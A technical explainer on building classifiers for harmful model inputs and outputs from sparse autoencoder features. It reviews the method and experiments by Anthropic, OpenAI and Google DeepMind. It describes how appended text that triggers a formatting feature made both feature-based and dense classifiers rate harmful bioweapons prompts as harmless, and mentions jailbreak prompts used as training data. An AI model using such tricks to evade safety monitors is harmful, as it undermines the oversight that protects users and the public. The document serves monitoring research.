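# Sparse autoencoder features as inputs to a classifier for harmful model outputs

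## How sparse autoencoder features become a harm classifier

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal state of a language model as a very long list of numbers, almost all of them zero at any moment. Many of the entries respond to something a person can recognise, such as a famous bridge, a field of science or a security flaw in code. Researchers first built SAEs to study how language models work. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then reported entries for deception, bias and dangerous content in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. This finding suggested that a program could monitor such entries and raise an alarm whenever harmful content passes through the model.

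Developers already have two other tools for this job. A safeguard model is a separate language model that labels a prompt or a response safe or unsafe. A dense probe is a linear classifier applied to the model's internal state without an autoencoder. The dense probe is the closer alternative because it uses the same input as the SAE and takes very little compute to run.

### Activations and the autoencoder

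A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a vector of numbers called an activation. An activation in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers, according to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), in which Alibaba's Qwen Team published SAEs for its own models. Most SAE work takes activations from the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads from and adds its output to.

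An activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. Mallagundla and Patel (2026) point out in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* that the model therefore computes the same activation whether it reads a token in a finished text or writes that token. This lets a developer train a detector on finished texts and run it while the model is still writing a response.

The individual entries of an activation rarely correspond to one concept. Templeton and colleagues start from the hypothesis that a model represents concepts as directions in the space of activations, and that it fits in more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost, but not quite, at right angles. An SAE is a way to recover such directions. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer vector $f(x)$, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the activation:

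$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $f(x)$ is a feature. Feature $i$ has a row $w_i$ in the encoder matrix and a bias $b_i$, and its pre-activation is $w_i \cdot x + b_i$. The function $\sigma$ then keeps some pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. A feature "fires" on a token when its value after $\sigma$ is above zero.

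Training an SAE requires a lot of text but no labels. Training minimises the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ while keeping the number of active features small, and the main types of SAE differ in how they limit this number.

The oldest type of SAE uses the ReLU function, $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, which sets negative values to zero. Templeton and colleagues used it for three SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and added a penalty proportional to the size of the active features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The penalty also lowers the values of features that should be active, a side effect known as shrinkage.

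JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold $\theta_i$. It leaves pre-activations above the threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jumping Ahead* that ReLU lets some false signals through because a feature's pre-activation is low but not always negative when its concept is absent. Lowering the bias would remove these false signals but also shrink the true ones. A separate threshold removes the false signals without shrinking the true ones.

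The top-k rule keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations at each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active features, so no sparsity penalty is necessary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used the rule at OpenAI to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* also use it, with $k$ set to 50 or 100.

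### From tokens to a verdict

The first step in building a classifier is to decide whether it will label a user's prompt, a model's response or a whole session of several exchanges. A prompt classifier detects harmful requests and can stop them before the model answers, but it has no information about what the model would have said. The model may refuse a harmful request, or give a harmful answer to a request that looks innocent. Only a response classifier can tell these cases apart, and a high score on prompts is weak evidence that a classifier will work on responses.

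A detector meant to judge the response can also react to the prompt. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system that monitors responses as a model writes them, takes the user's prompt as input along with the response, because the meaning of an answer often depends on the question. If the detector also uses features from the prompt's tokens, a harmful question can trigger it even when the response is a polite refusal. Restricting it to the response's tokens only partly helps, because the activations at those tokens carry information about the earlier text, including the prompt.

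The second decision is which model's activations to use. They can come from the model that writes the response, in which case they require no extra computation, or from a different model that processes the text afterwards. Fang and colleagues chose a safeguard model, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, arguing that a model with safety training already encodes risk token by token. The resulting score depends on what the safeguard model has learned as well as on the quality of the SAE.

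The developer also has to choose which layer's features to use. Templeton and colleagues used the middle layer, where they expected to find abstract features. *Qwen-Scope* provides a separate SAE for every layer of seven models, so the developer has to use labelled data to choose among them.

The format of the encoded text matters. In Anthropic's research note *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found that the data for the language model, the SAE and the classifier should either all include the tags that mark human and assistant turns or all omit them. Fang and colleagues left out the model's special control tokens because developers usually train SAEs on plain text, and control tokens tend to produce abnormally large activations that can distort the features.

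#### Pooling

The encoder now supplies one long vector per token, while most datasets carry one label per text. Max-pooling closes this gap by representing the text with the highest value that each feature reaches at any token:

$$v_j = \max_t f_j(x_t)$$

Fang and colleagues prefer max-pooling because a few words are often enough to make a text unsafe, and averaging over several hundred tokens would dilute them. The main alternative is to use only the features at the last token, where the model has already processed the whole text. According to Bricken and colleagues, max-pooling leaves about 100 times as many active features per prompt. This gives the classifier more information, but also more chances to fit accidental patterns in the training data. Because adding tokens can raise a maximum but never lower it, a threshold that suits short prompts may produce many false alarms on long responses.

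#### Selection

An SAE has tens of thousands or millions of features, of which only a few are likely to bear on harm. The simplest way to find them is to compare harmful and harmless texts one feature at a time. Fang and colleagues compute the standardised mean difference,

$$s_j = \frac{\text{mean}_{\text{unsafe}}(v_j) - \text{mean}_{\text{safe}}(v_j)}{\text{sd}_{\text{unsafe}}(v_j) + \text{sd}_{\text{safe}}(v_j)}$$

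where sd is the standard deviation, and typically keep the 32 features with the highest scores. The denominator penalises features whose values fluctuate widely within either group. *Qwen-Scope* uses a cruder measure, the share of toxic texts on which a feature fires minus the share of clean texts on which it fires.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose a feature fires on every text, at a value near 5 when the text is harmful and near 1 when it is not. The difference in firing rates is zero, so the feature would rank very high on the first measure but be discarded under the second. On the other hand, occasional extreme values do not distort a firing rate. Fang and colleagues also tried correlation, mutual information and each feature's own accuracy as a detector, and report very similar rankings.

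A third approach selects features while training the classifier. Bricken and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the features with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights and drives most of them to exactly zero. For raw activations, which have not been passed through an autoencoder, they used an L2 penalty on the squared weights, which shrinks the weights without setting them to zero. When two features fire on the same texts, the L1 penalty tends to keep only one, whereas ranking features separately can fill the list with near-duplicates.

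The choice of features can matter a good deal. Mallagundla and Patel labelled tokens by business topic rather than by harm, and kept 150 of 16,384 features at each of ten layers in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. One of their detectors scored 87.4 out of 100 with the features that were most active overall, and 96.4 with the features that differed most between topics.

#### Combination

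A single-feature detector flags a text when the value of one selected feature passes a threshold. With several features, the simplest rule is the OR-rule of *Qwen-Scope*, which flags a text if any selected feature fires at any token. Adding a feature to an OR-rule can only add flags, so recall (the share of harmful texts that the rule flags) and the number of false alarms can increase but not decrease. If ten features each fire on 1% of harmless texts, the rule flags between 1% and 10% of them, depending on how often the features fire on the same texts.

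Counting every value above zero as an alarm can also flag text that is only loosely related to a feature's concept. Templeton and colleagues found that features become less specific as their values fall. For example, their feature for the Golden Gate Bridge fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. A higher threshold would exclude such loose associations but reduce recall somewhat.

A weighted sum uses the strength of each feature as well as its presence. Fang and colleagues multiply the value of each selected feature at the current token by the feature's score $s_j$, add up the results and stop the response when the total passes a threshold. To select the features, they used pooled texts, in which each feature contributes its highest value across all tokens. With positive weights, the total at one token can never exceed the same sum over pooled features, so a threshold fitted to one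 does not transfer to the other.

Logistic regression fits the weights to the labels and converts the weighted sum into a probability. When it uses $k$ selected features, it is called a k-sparse probe. Unlike the OR-rule, it can treat a feature as evidence that a text is harmless by giving it a negative weight. A decision tree checks whether individual features exceed thresholds, one after another, so it can express conditions such as "this feature and that one". A random forest averages many such trees. Fang and colleagues tested a random forest over 10,000 features, but this loses the small, inspectable list of features that makes the approach attractive.

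### One feature is a linear probe

It may seem that an SAE feature is a different kind of object from a probe. For a single feature, the algebra shows otherwise. The value of a ReLU feature is

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

A detector that raises an alarm when this value exceeds a threshold $\tau$ (zero or higher) is equivalent to one that checks whether $w_i \cdot x > \tau - b_i$. It is therefore a linear classifier, which multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cutoff. The same is true for a JumpReLU feature, with $\tau$ replaced by the larger of $\tau$ and $\theta_i$. Rectification removes only how far a pre-activation lay below zero, or below its threshold in the JumpReLU case.

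Training a dense probe adjusts all 4,096 weights to separate harmful examples from harmless ones. A single-feature detector instead takes its weights from one row of the SAE's encoder, which was trained to reconstruct activations without any harm labels. Labels are used only to choose the row and set a cutoff. Specifying one row out of 65,536 takes 16 bits, far less information than goes into fitting 4,096 weights. The detector is therefore less able to overfit a small training set, but it also cannot correct a direction that is slightly wrong.

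For single tokens, the best possible dense probe does at least as well on its training data as any ReLU or JumpReLU feature, because the probe could use the same direction as the feature. A feature can therefore outperform that probe only on other data.

Gao and colleagues ran an early test of single features as classifiers. They assembled 61 datasets with yes-or-no labels, fitted a logistic curve to each feature's pre-activation and recorded the best feature for each dataset. The best features clearly outperformed the best single entries of the residual stream. Single entries are a weak baseline, since a dense probe uses all the entries at once.

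A classifier that uses several features is no longer equivalent to a linear probe. For example, an OR-rule on two features flags every activation that lies beyond either of two planes, and no single linear cutoff can mark out that region. A classifier on a few features can therefore draw boundaries that a dense probe cannot, but it is limited to the directions the SAE supplies. With a top-k SAE, even a single feature is not equivalent to a linear probe, because it can fall to zero just because other features at the same token are stronger.

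### The cost of encoding

Computing one feature's pre-activation takes one multiplication for each entry of the activation. For Qwen3-8B, that is 4,096 multiplications per token, the same as for a dense probe. A classifier with 32 features uses 32 encoder rows and takes 131,072 multiplications per token. The full encoder in *Qwen-Scope* has 65,536 features for this model and takes about 268 million, or 2,048 times as many. Detection doesn't use the decoder, so a developer can leave it out.

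The language model performs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, so running the full encoder at one layer adds only about 3% to the computation. Running it at all 36 layers would take more computation than the model itself. Keeping only selected encoder rows also saves memory. The rows that Mallagundla and Patel selected from ten SAEs contain 1.73 million parameters for the smaller of their two models and 3.84 million for the larger, compared with 378 million and 839 million for the complete SAEs.

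This saving is possible when each feature has its own cutoff, as with ReLU and JumpReLU. A standard top-k SAE keeps only the features with the k largest pre-activations, so the program has to compute all 65,536 pre-activations to find the value of one feature. The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* are top-k SAEs, so the figure of 131,072 multiplications would apply to them only if the top-k rule were replaced with a cutoff for each feature.

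Gao and colleagues replaced the top-k rule with a fixed threshold after training and found that the SAE rebuilt activations equally well, but did worse if the threshold left more features active than in training. A later paper, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), makes this switch part of its method. During training, the method applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others. After training, it applies one fixed threshold to every feature. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the switch is meant to stop the features of one input from depending on the rest of the batch. The fixed threshold also makes it possible to compute only the selected rows.

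Published descriptions do not always make clear which case applies. Fang and colleagues describe a top-k SAE in one appendix but a ReLU encoder in another, and the compute needed to run their 32 features depends on which is correct.

### Measuring a classifier

Suppose that a classifier gives three harmful texts the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless texts the scores 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.6, it flags two of the three harmful texts and one of the four harmless ones. Recall, also known as the true positive rate, is the share of harmful texts that it flags, here 2/3. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 1/4. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are in fact harmful, here 2 out of 3. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

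$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which also comes to 2/3. All four figures depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.60 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 6/7 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic, is the probability that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one, so it does not depend on a threshold. The example contains 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs. The harmful text with a score of 0.9 scores higher than all four harmless texts, and those with 0.7 and 0.4 each score higher than three, which makes 10 pairs out of 12, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The receiver operating characteristic is the curve that plots recall against the false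 positive rate as the threshold moves.

Each measure can mislead. Precision and F1 depend on the mix of texts in the test set, and precision drops when harmful texts are rarer in real traffic than in the test set. On a test set that is half harmful, a classifier that flags everything has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, so an F1 of 0.70 is a poor result. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including thresholds that produce far more false alarms than any operator would accept.

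Sparse features add a complication because many texts score exactly zero. For example, a feature that fires on 60% of harmful texts and no harmless ones has an AUROC of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, counting ties as half. That looks mediocre, although every text it flags is harmful. However, no threshold can raise recall above 60% without flagging every text. Using the pre-activation instead of the feature's value would break the ties and rank the remaining texts.

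The choice of test data matters at least as much as the choice of measure. An in-distribution test set contains unseen examples from the same sources as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test set uses different sources, wordings, languages or types of attack. Bricken and colleagues, for example, translated prompts into Korean, Hebrew and base64, which encodes text as letters and digits. An in-distribution test shows whether the classifier has memorised individual examples, but not whether it relies on a spurious feature. Such a feature predicts the label in the training data for a reason unrelated to harm, and the same coincidence is present in the in-distribution test set.

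### What the autoencoder may add or lose

A classifier built on SAE features may need only a handful of them, which keeps it small. With so few parameters to fit, it may also overfit less and work better on unfamiliar text. Its decisions should be easier to interpret because, as the Qwen Team stresses in *Qwen-Scope*, an operator can trace every alarm to a particular feature, layer and token. The developer may then be able to spot and remove a spurious feature that would stay hidden among the weights of a dense probe.

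Readability has limits, however, because people usually work out what a feature means from the texts on which it fires. Those texts indicate how specific the feature is, but not which harmful texts it misses. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they found such misses, which lower recall, harder to measure than specificity.

The main worry is that the SAE may discard information the classifier needs, because it is trained to reconstruct activations in general, with no special weight on harm. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and Templeton and colleagues describe their set of features as incomplete. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions from their 16-million-feature SAE, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the computation. Neither figure measures how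 much information about harm is lost. The missing information could be irrelevant to a harm classifier, or it could include a rare concept that its decision depends on.

Bricken and colleagues found some sign of the latter. Where their features did worse than raw activations, adding information from the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct, closed the gap. But the residual alone performed about as well as the features, and they did not investigate why, so it is hard to say exactly what the features had missed.

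Features are computed from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks. If they make better inputs, it must be because they present the same information in a form that a simple classifier can learn from more reliably, especially when there are few labelled examples or the test data differ from the training data. Mallagundla and Patel review experiments comparing features with activations and describe the question of which works better as contested.

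## Anthropic's classifier for bioweapons prompts

Anthropic ran an early comparison in October 2024, using prompts about biological weapons. Bricken and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and ask readers to treat them like a colleague's short talk at a lab meeting. Researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and MIT have since compared their own findings with Anthropic's.

Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests and give them standing instructions in a system prompt. Bricken and colleagues hoped that a classifier's errors would not be strongly correlated with those of these existing safeguards, so that a developer could use them together. If two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests, only 1% get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% do when both miss the same requests.

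### Prompts, models and classifiers

The classifier classifies the user's prompt and does not use the model's response. The activations come from the residual stream at the middle layer of the model that receives the prompt. Both the harmful and the harmless prompts deal with biology, so recognising the subject is not enough to tell them apart.

All the training prompts are synthetic (machine-generated). The test data consist of five synthetic sets, numbered 1 to 5, and one set labelled "human". Set 1 comes from the same distribution as the training data, and Anthropic used a held-out part of the set to choose the strength of the penalty on the weights. Set 3 contains the prompts from set 2, translated into other languages and encodings. The human set is probably the closest to what real users would write.

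Bricken and colleagues ran the comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet and a small research model with 18 layers. The SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had one million features. Set 1 was not available for this model, so they tuned the penalty on set 2, which makes the set 2 results a slightly less independent test.

The difference between the two classifiers' penalties, L1 for features and L2 for raw activations, probably matters little. In similar experiments at OpenAI, Tillman and Mossing saw no change in performance when they varied the type of penalty (*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, 2025).

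### Results by test set

On the 18-layer model, max-pooled features did about as well as raw activations on the synthetic sets, perhaps slightly better. On the human set, classifiers that used only the last token did better than those with max-pooling. The pattern was similar for Claude 3 Sonnet, where max-pooled features did best on synthetic prompts and raw activations did slightly better on the human set.

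Features had a larger advantage over raw activations on the translated and encoded prompts of set 3 than on the original prompts of set 2. On set 3, the feature classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. This means it ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 4 of every 100 pairs, compared with about 10 for raw activations. This test used an SAE trained on a mix with 90% biology data.

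Bricken and colleagues also describe a question about the long-term effects of pneumonia, written once in full and once in heavily abbreviated spelling. The classifier that used raw activations labelled the two versions differently, while the feature classifier correctly labelled both harmless. They conclude that feature classifiers may generalise better to unfamiliar formats.

However, the human set is also out of distribution, and the features did worse on it. Tillman and Mossing can therefore cite the same experiments as evidence that max-pooled features generalise poorly. The conclusion depends on whether the unfamiliar data are translations of machine-generated prompts or prompts from a different source.

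Tillman and Mossing's results are also mixed. They used activations from a version of GPT-4o and 2,610 passages, both single prompts and conversations of several turns, that experts had labelled for harassment, violence and other restricted content. Max-pooled features beat raw activations, even though the SAE had no special training on such content. But when they trained the classifiers on English passages and tested them on other languages, max-pooled features transferred worse than raw activations at the last token.

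This seems to contradict the result on set 3, although the two tests differ in important ways. Set 3 repeats the content of set 2, whereas the non-English passages at OpenAI were separate texts. Anthropic's SAE was also trained on a great deal of biology text, which may have given it features for biological concepts that work across languages. Not all features do. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes one that detects the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English text but 0.64 in French translations, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all.

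Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that Anthropic's result comes from a single task, which may be one of the minority on which features perform better.

### Chat tags, biology data and pooling

Bricken and colleagues found that three choices made a significant difference. The first was using human and assistant tags consistently. Adding the tags to the classifier's data improved the feature classifier, and consistency also mattered for raw activations. This is likely because the tags affect the activations at all later tokens, so an SAE trained on one format receives unfamiliar inputs from the other. Tillman and Mossing applied the same principle by putting isolated passages inside a user message and fine-tuning their SAE on chat data.

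#### More biology in the SAE's training data

The second choice was to include far more biology in the SAE's training data than ordinary text would contain. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) explains that this seemed necessary because even the SAE with 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet had few features specific to bioweapons. The most relevant features responded to materials for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs.

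The team then added synthetic bioweapons data to the training mix. Afterwards, the most important feature for predicting harmful prompts responded to text about modifying pathogens, and another important one responded to text about dispersing viral particles. A general-purpose SAE may therefore lack the features required for a particular harm classifier, and enlarging it may not be the most efficient remedy.

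Oversampling improved the classifier on every test set except the human one. The SAE may have partly learned how synthetic prompts are written, as well as more about biology. SAE training uses no labels, so the classifier could not have learned the answers from it. But an SAE trained on a lot of synthetic text can learn features for its style, which would help only on other synthetic text.

#### Maximum or last token

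The third choice was between max-pooling and using the last token. Bricken and colleagues were not sure why the last token worked better on the human set alone, but they suspected that max-pooling led the classifier to overfit to the synthetic data, which contained several accidental correlations.

Max-pooling works better on features than on raw activations because a feature combines the entries of an activation before pooling. Suppose a concept corresponds to the first entry of an activation minus the second, and two tokens have the activations (3, 3) and (1, 0). A feature for this concept has the values 0 and 1 at these tokens, and max-pooling returns 1. Pooling the raw entries separately gives (3, 3), so a linear classifier that subtracts the second entry from the first would get 0, as if the concept were absent from the whole text.

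Despite this problem, Bricken and colleagues report that pooling improved results on synthetic prompts for both features and raw activations. Tillman and Mossing, however, found that pooling worsened results for raw activations. A fair comparison should therefore test pooled features against raw activations from the last token, as Anthropic's did, and raw activations pooled in more flexible ways, as well as against ordinary pooled raw activations.

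One such method, attention-based pooling, learns how much weight to give each token. Bricken and colleagues suggested that it might improve results for both kinds of input. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that it eliminated more than half of the cases where max-pooled features beat raw activations. The benefit of max-pooling also varies with the task. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that max-pooling helped only slightly in classifying harmful intent in prompts, perhaps because the model already gathers this information at the token that ends the user's turn.

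In 2026, Anthropic also experimented with turn-averaged SAEs, which average the residual stream over all tokens in one human or assistant turn. It developed them mainly because even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, too many for a person to study comfortably.

### A decision tree with three features

A logistic regression on features can still involve many weights. To get something simpler, Bricken and colleagues trained decision trees. They illustrate the idea with a simplified tree of depth two, meaning that it makes two tests on each prompt. It has one test at the top and one on each branch, so it uses three features in total. They respond to:

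- mentions of contagious or dangerous pathogens;
- ways to turn something into an aerosol;
- ways to keep a pathogen viable.

All three thresholds are close to zero, so the tree mostly checks whether each feature fires. An operator could read the whole rule in a few seconds and see which tests led to a particular alarm.

This simplicity reduces accuracy. The trees in the main comparison had a lower AUROC than logistic regression, even at a depth of five, which did best on the validation data. A tree of that depth can make up to 31 different tests, so this result does not measure the three-feature version, which is likely to perform worse.

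Part of the loss comes from using a decision tree as the classifier. Each prompt ends up at one of the tree's endpoints and receives that endpoint's score. A tree of depth two can assign only four different scores, and a tree of depth five at most 32. Many harmful and harmless prompts therefore tie, which limits how well the tree can rank them. Logistic regression adds up evidence from all its inputs and can give almost every prompt a different score.

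A small number of features may do better in a weighted sum than in a tree. Tillman and Mossing got their best results with about 1,000 features, but ten gave competitive results on harassment when they used all the training data. On violence and other tasks, using fewer features reduced performance somewhat more.

Decision trees trained on features outperformed those trained on raw activations. Like the early test by Gao and colleagues, this is evidence that features work better than single activation entries, but not that they work better than a dense probe.

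### What the autoencoder leaves out

Bricken and colleagues first trained a logistic regression with an L2 penalty on the residual, $x - \hat{x}$, alone. They then gave its predicted probability to the usual L1 regression as an input alongside the features. This closed the gap with raw activations in the test that used Claude 3 Sonnet and last-token inputs.

The residual alone did about as well as the features, which shows that the residual contains relevant information but not that the features are missing that information. A linear classifier can work with a very faint signal. If an SAE returned exactly 90% of every activation, for example, the residual would be $0.1x$, and the squared error would be only 1% of the activation's squared length. A classifier could still produce the same scores from the residual as from the full activation by multiplying its weights by ten.

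Bricken and colleagues suggest that shrinkage leaves part of each feature in the residual, but they did not test this.

A different explanation is that the SAE never learned some of the relevant directions. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used a linear map to predict the residual from the original activation. For SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, the map predicted about half of the residual, although the share ranged from 15% to 72%. They found that the map was not mostly reversing shrinkage, and they interpret the results to mean that the SAEs largely fail to learn some groups of directions.

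These SAEs used JumpReLU or the top-k rule, which avoid the L1 penalty, so the finding does not rule out shrinkage in Anthropic's case. But it means that a residual can retain a lot of linear information even without shrinkage. Training on a specific domain may reduce this loss. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained on clinical text left a smaller residual than general-purpose SAEs for the same model, and less of that residual was linearly predictable. If the same holds for biology, oversampling may move useful information from the residual into the features.

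Shrinkage leaves the residual with fainter copies of what the features already contain, but an unlearned direction may be available to a harm classifier only through the residual. Adding the residual improved the last-token classifier on Claude 3 Sonnet, which suggests that at least some of its information was hard to obtain from a sparse set of features. However, the program then has to run the decoder as well as the encoder, and because the extra input is the output of a dense probe, an operator can no longer trace the whole decision to readable features.

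### The academic-formatting feature

Readable features helped reveal a fault in the training data. Bricken and colleagues looked at the features with the largest weights in the classifier and the prompts on which each one fired. One feature had a large negative weight, so it counted as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless. It fired on requests for academic formatting, such as instructions about length and headings, which have no bearing on whether a request is dangerous.

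The feature fired on 10–15% of prompts in synthetic sets 1 to 3, and a strong majority of these prompts were harmless. Such a feature is a poor classifier on its own. For example, if it fired on 96 of 500 harmless prompts (19.2%) and 24 of 500 harmful ones (4.8%), its AUROC would be only about 0.57. But logistic regression can give it a large weight, because the weight reflects how strongly the feature changes the odds when it fires. The feature can therefore decide how the few prompts that trigger it are classified.

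#### Why removing it lowered the scores

Bricken and colleagues removed the feature by setting its value to zero everywhere, then retrained the classifier. Performance fell on synthetic sets 1 to 3 but not on sets 4 and 5, and the effect on the human set was neutral. A developer who looked only at the first three sets might conclude that the feature was valuable and put it back.

The scores fell because the test data contained the same accidental correlation. Set 1 comes from the same source as the training data, and the feature fired in a similar pattern on sets 2 and 3. On all three sets, the classifier gained accuracy by treating academic formatting as a sign that a prompt was harmless. The neutral result on the human set indicates that this shortcut helped little on prompts from another source.

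This also makes the best result for features less convincing. Translation preserves any request for a certain format, so set 3 has the same correlation as set 2, and the feature still fired on set 3. Features may detect the formatting cue more reliably in other languages without detecting harm any better, which could explain part of the difference between 0.96 and 0.90. A stronger test would balance academic formatting between harmful and harmless prompts before translating them.

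#### Misleading both classifiers

Bricken and colleagues then used the formatting feature to attack the classifiers. They randomly selected 300 harmful prompts from the training data, which the classifiers generally rated as very likely to be harmful. They made three versions of each prompt, each with a different short piece of added text that strongly triggered the feature. Both the feature classifier and the classifier on raw activations rated almost all of the resulting 900 prompts as harmless, although the prompts still contained the harmful requests.

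For comparison, the researchers also found the raw activation entries with the largest weights and took the text to add from the examples where those entries were highest. This attack was far less effective against both classifiers, which still flagged the vast majority of the prompts.

The dense probe had evidently learned the same shortcut as the feature classifier. Readable features made the shortcut easier to find but did not prevent the classifier from relying on it. Readable features can also help an attacker, because a weakness found through an SAE may also be exploitable in a dense probe on the same model.

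Bricken and colleagues consider SAE features particularly well suited to finding spurious correlations, but other methods can find them too. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE feature to find a punctuation cue in a dataset of human and AI-written text. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation, so they could have identified the cue without the SAE.

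Interpretability researcher Sam Marks argues that the main advantage of features comes after a developer discovers a spurious cue. The developer can then switch off the relevant features, even without labelled data that separate the cue from the real concept. Another participant in the same online discussion doubted that this situation would often arise, since a developer could create the missing data with similar effort. This looks feasible for academic formatting, because adding harmful prompts with that formatting to the training data would remove the correlation for both types of classifier.

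### From prompts to responses

A classifier trained on these prompts could misclassify responses. A refusal can name the method the model declines to explain, and the features for pathogens, aerosols and viability would probably fire on that mention. Because the thresholds in the three-feature tree are close to zero, the tree could treat such a refusal much like detailed instructions.

The formatting feature could cause more errors on responses than on prompts. Models often organise long answers with headings, summaries and references. If the feature fires on such text, its negative weight would lower the scores of many thorough answers, including harmful ones, even when no one is trying to deceive the classifier.

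The work at OpenAI comes somewhat closer to a test on outputs, since some passages were conversations that included the assistant's replies. Tillman and Mossing found a smaller performance difference between features and raw activations when the data shifted between single prompts and conversations than when it shifted between languages. But each label applied to the whole passage, so a classifier could succeed by detecting a harmful request and ignoring the reply.

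A developer could adapt Anthropic's classifier to responses without retraining the SAE, because the SAE's training does not depend on harm labels. The developer would have to select the features and fit the classifier's weights again, using labelled responses that include refusals and harmless scientific explanations.

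## Google DeepMind's comparison of one feature, several features and a dense probe

Most of Anthropic's classifiers used many features at once, so their scores give little indication of how well one feature works alone. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a more direct test, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, which compared single-feature detectors, k-sparse probes and a dense probe on the same prompts. They published it as informal research notes because they did not think it suited a paper.

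The Google DeepMind team had put a lot of effort into SAEs and wanted to know whether they helped with a task outside interpretability. Nobody has a list of the "true" concepts inside a language model, so researchers cannot check an SAE's features against one. The team chose classification of unfamiliar data because it thought a probe with only a few SAE features would have to rely on the most important concepts, which would give SAEs an advantage.

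### Harmful requests and harmless imitations

The classifiers detect harmful user prompts. They use activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, a Google chat model, because probes gave the most reliable results there. A prompt is labelled harmful if it asks for something harmful, whether the model refuses or complies, and even if it complies because of a jailbreak (text designed to defeat refusals).

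For training, Smith and colleagues took harmful prompts from HarmBench, a collection of requests for testing models' safeguards, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The two collections differ so much in subject that a classifier could do well by recognising dangerous topics. The team made this harder by adding jailbreaks to some of the harmful prompts. Most of these are instructions to play a role, and one is a string of characters designed to defeat refusals.

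The team also turned some prompts into harmless tasks without changing their original text. One version asks how many words the text contains. Another puts the text in a numbered list of instructions and tells the model to ignore that item. These prompts can contain every word of a harmful request without asking the model to carry it out.

The out-of-distribution set uses different sources: another collection of harmful requests, harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data. It also has two jailbreaks absent from the training data and two new harmless tasks, which ask the model to repeat the text in capitals or to list synonyms for its key words. Where jailbreaks varied in strength, the team trained on the weaker ones to make the final test harder. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples from the same distribution and 3,850 out-of-distribution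 examples.

### The question-mark feature

Before the final comparison, the researchers used SAE features to check their training data. They looked for the features whose average value differed most between harmful and harmless prompts, and one of these seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that only Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. The feature had revealed a shortcut unrelated to harm, as Anthropic's academic-formatting feature had.

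The two datasets had other differences in formatting, such as prompts that ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues standardised the formatting to remove these cues and trained all the classifiers on the cleaned data.

The dense probe therefore also benefited from the SAE. Without the cleaning, it would presumably have learned the same cues and done worse on new data. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this slightly biases the comparison against SAEs. The size of the effect is unclear, and measuring it would require training a dense probe on the original prompts. Smith and colleagues also think they could have found the cues without an SAE given more time, since Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar ones with simpler methods.

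A developer can clean data in this way without an SAE for the monitored model. The cues are in the prompts, so the developer can use SAEs for a small open model to find them before training a dense probe on a larger model.

### One feature, five features and twenty

The dense probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on both the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. An AUROC of 0.999 means that the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one of every 1,000 pairs. Smith and colleagues were surprised that such a simple classifier did so well on a task that seems to require some understanding of what the user wants.

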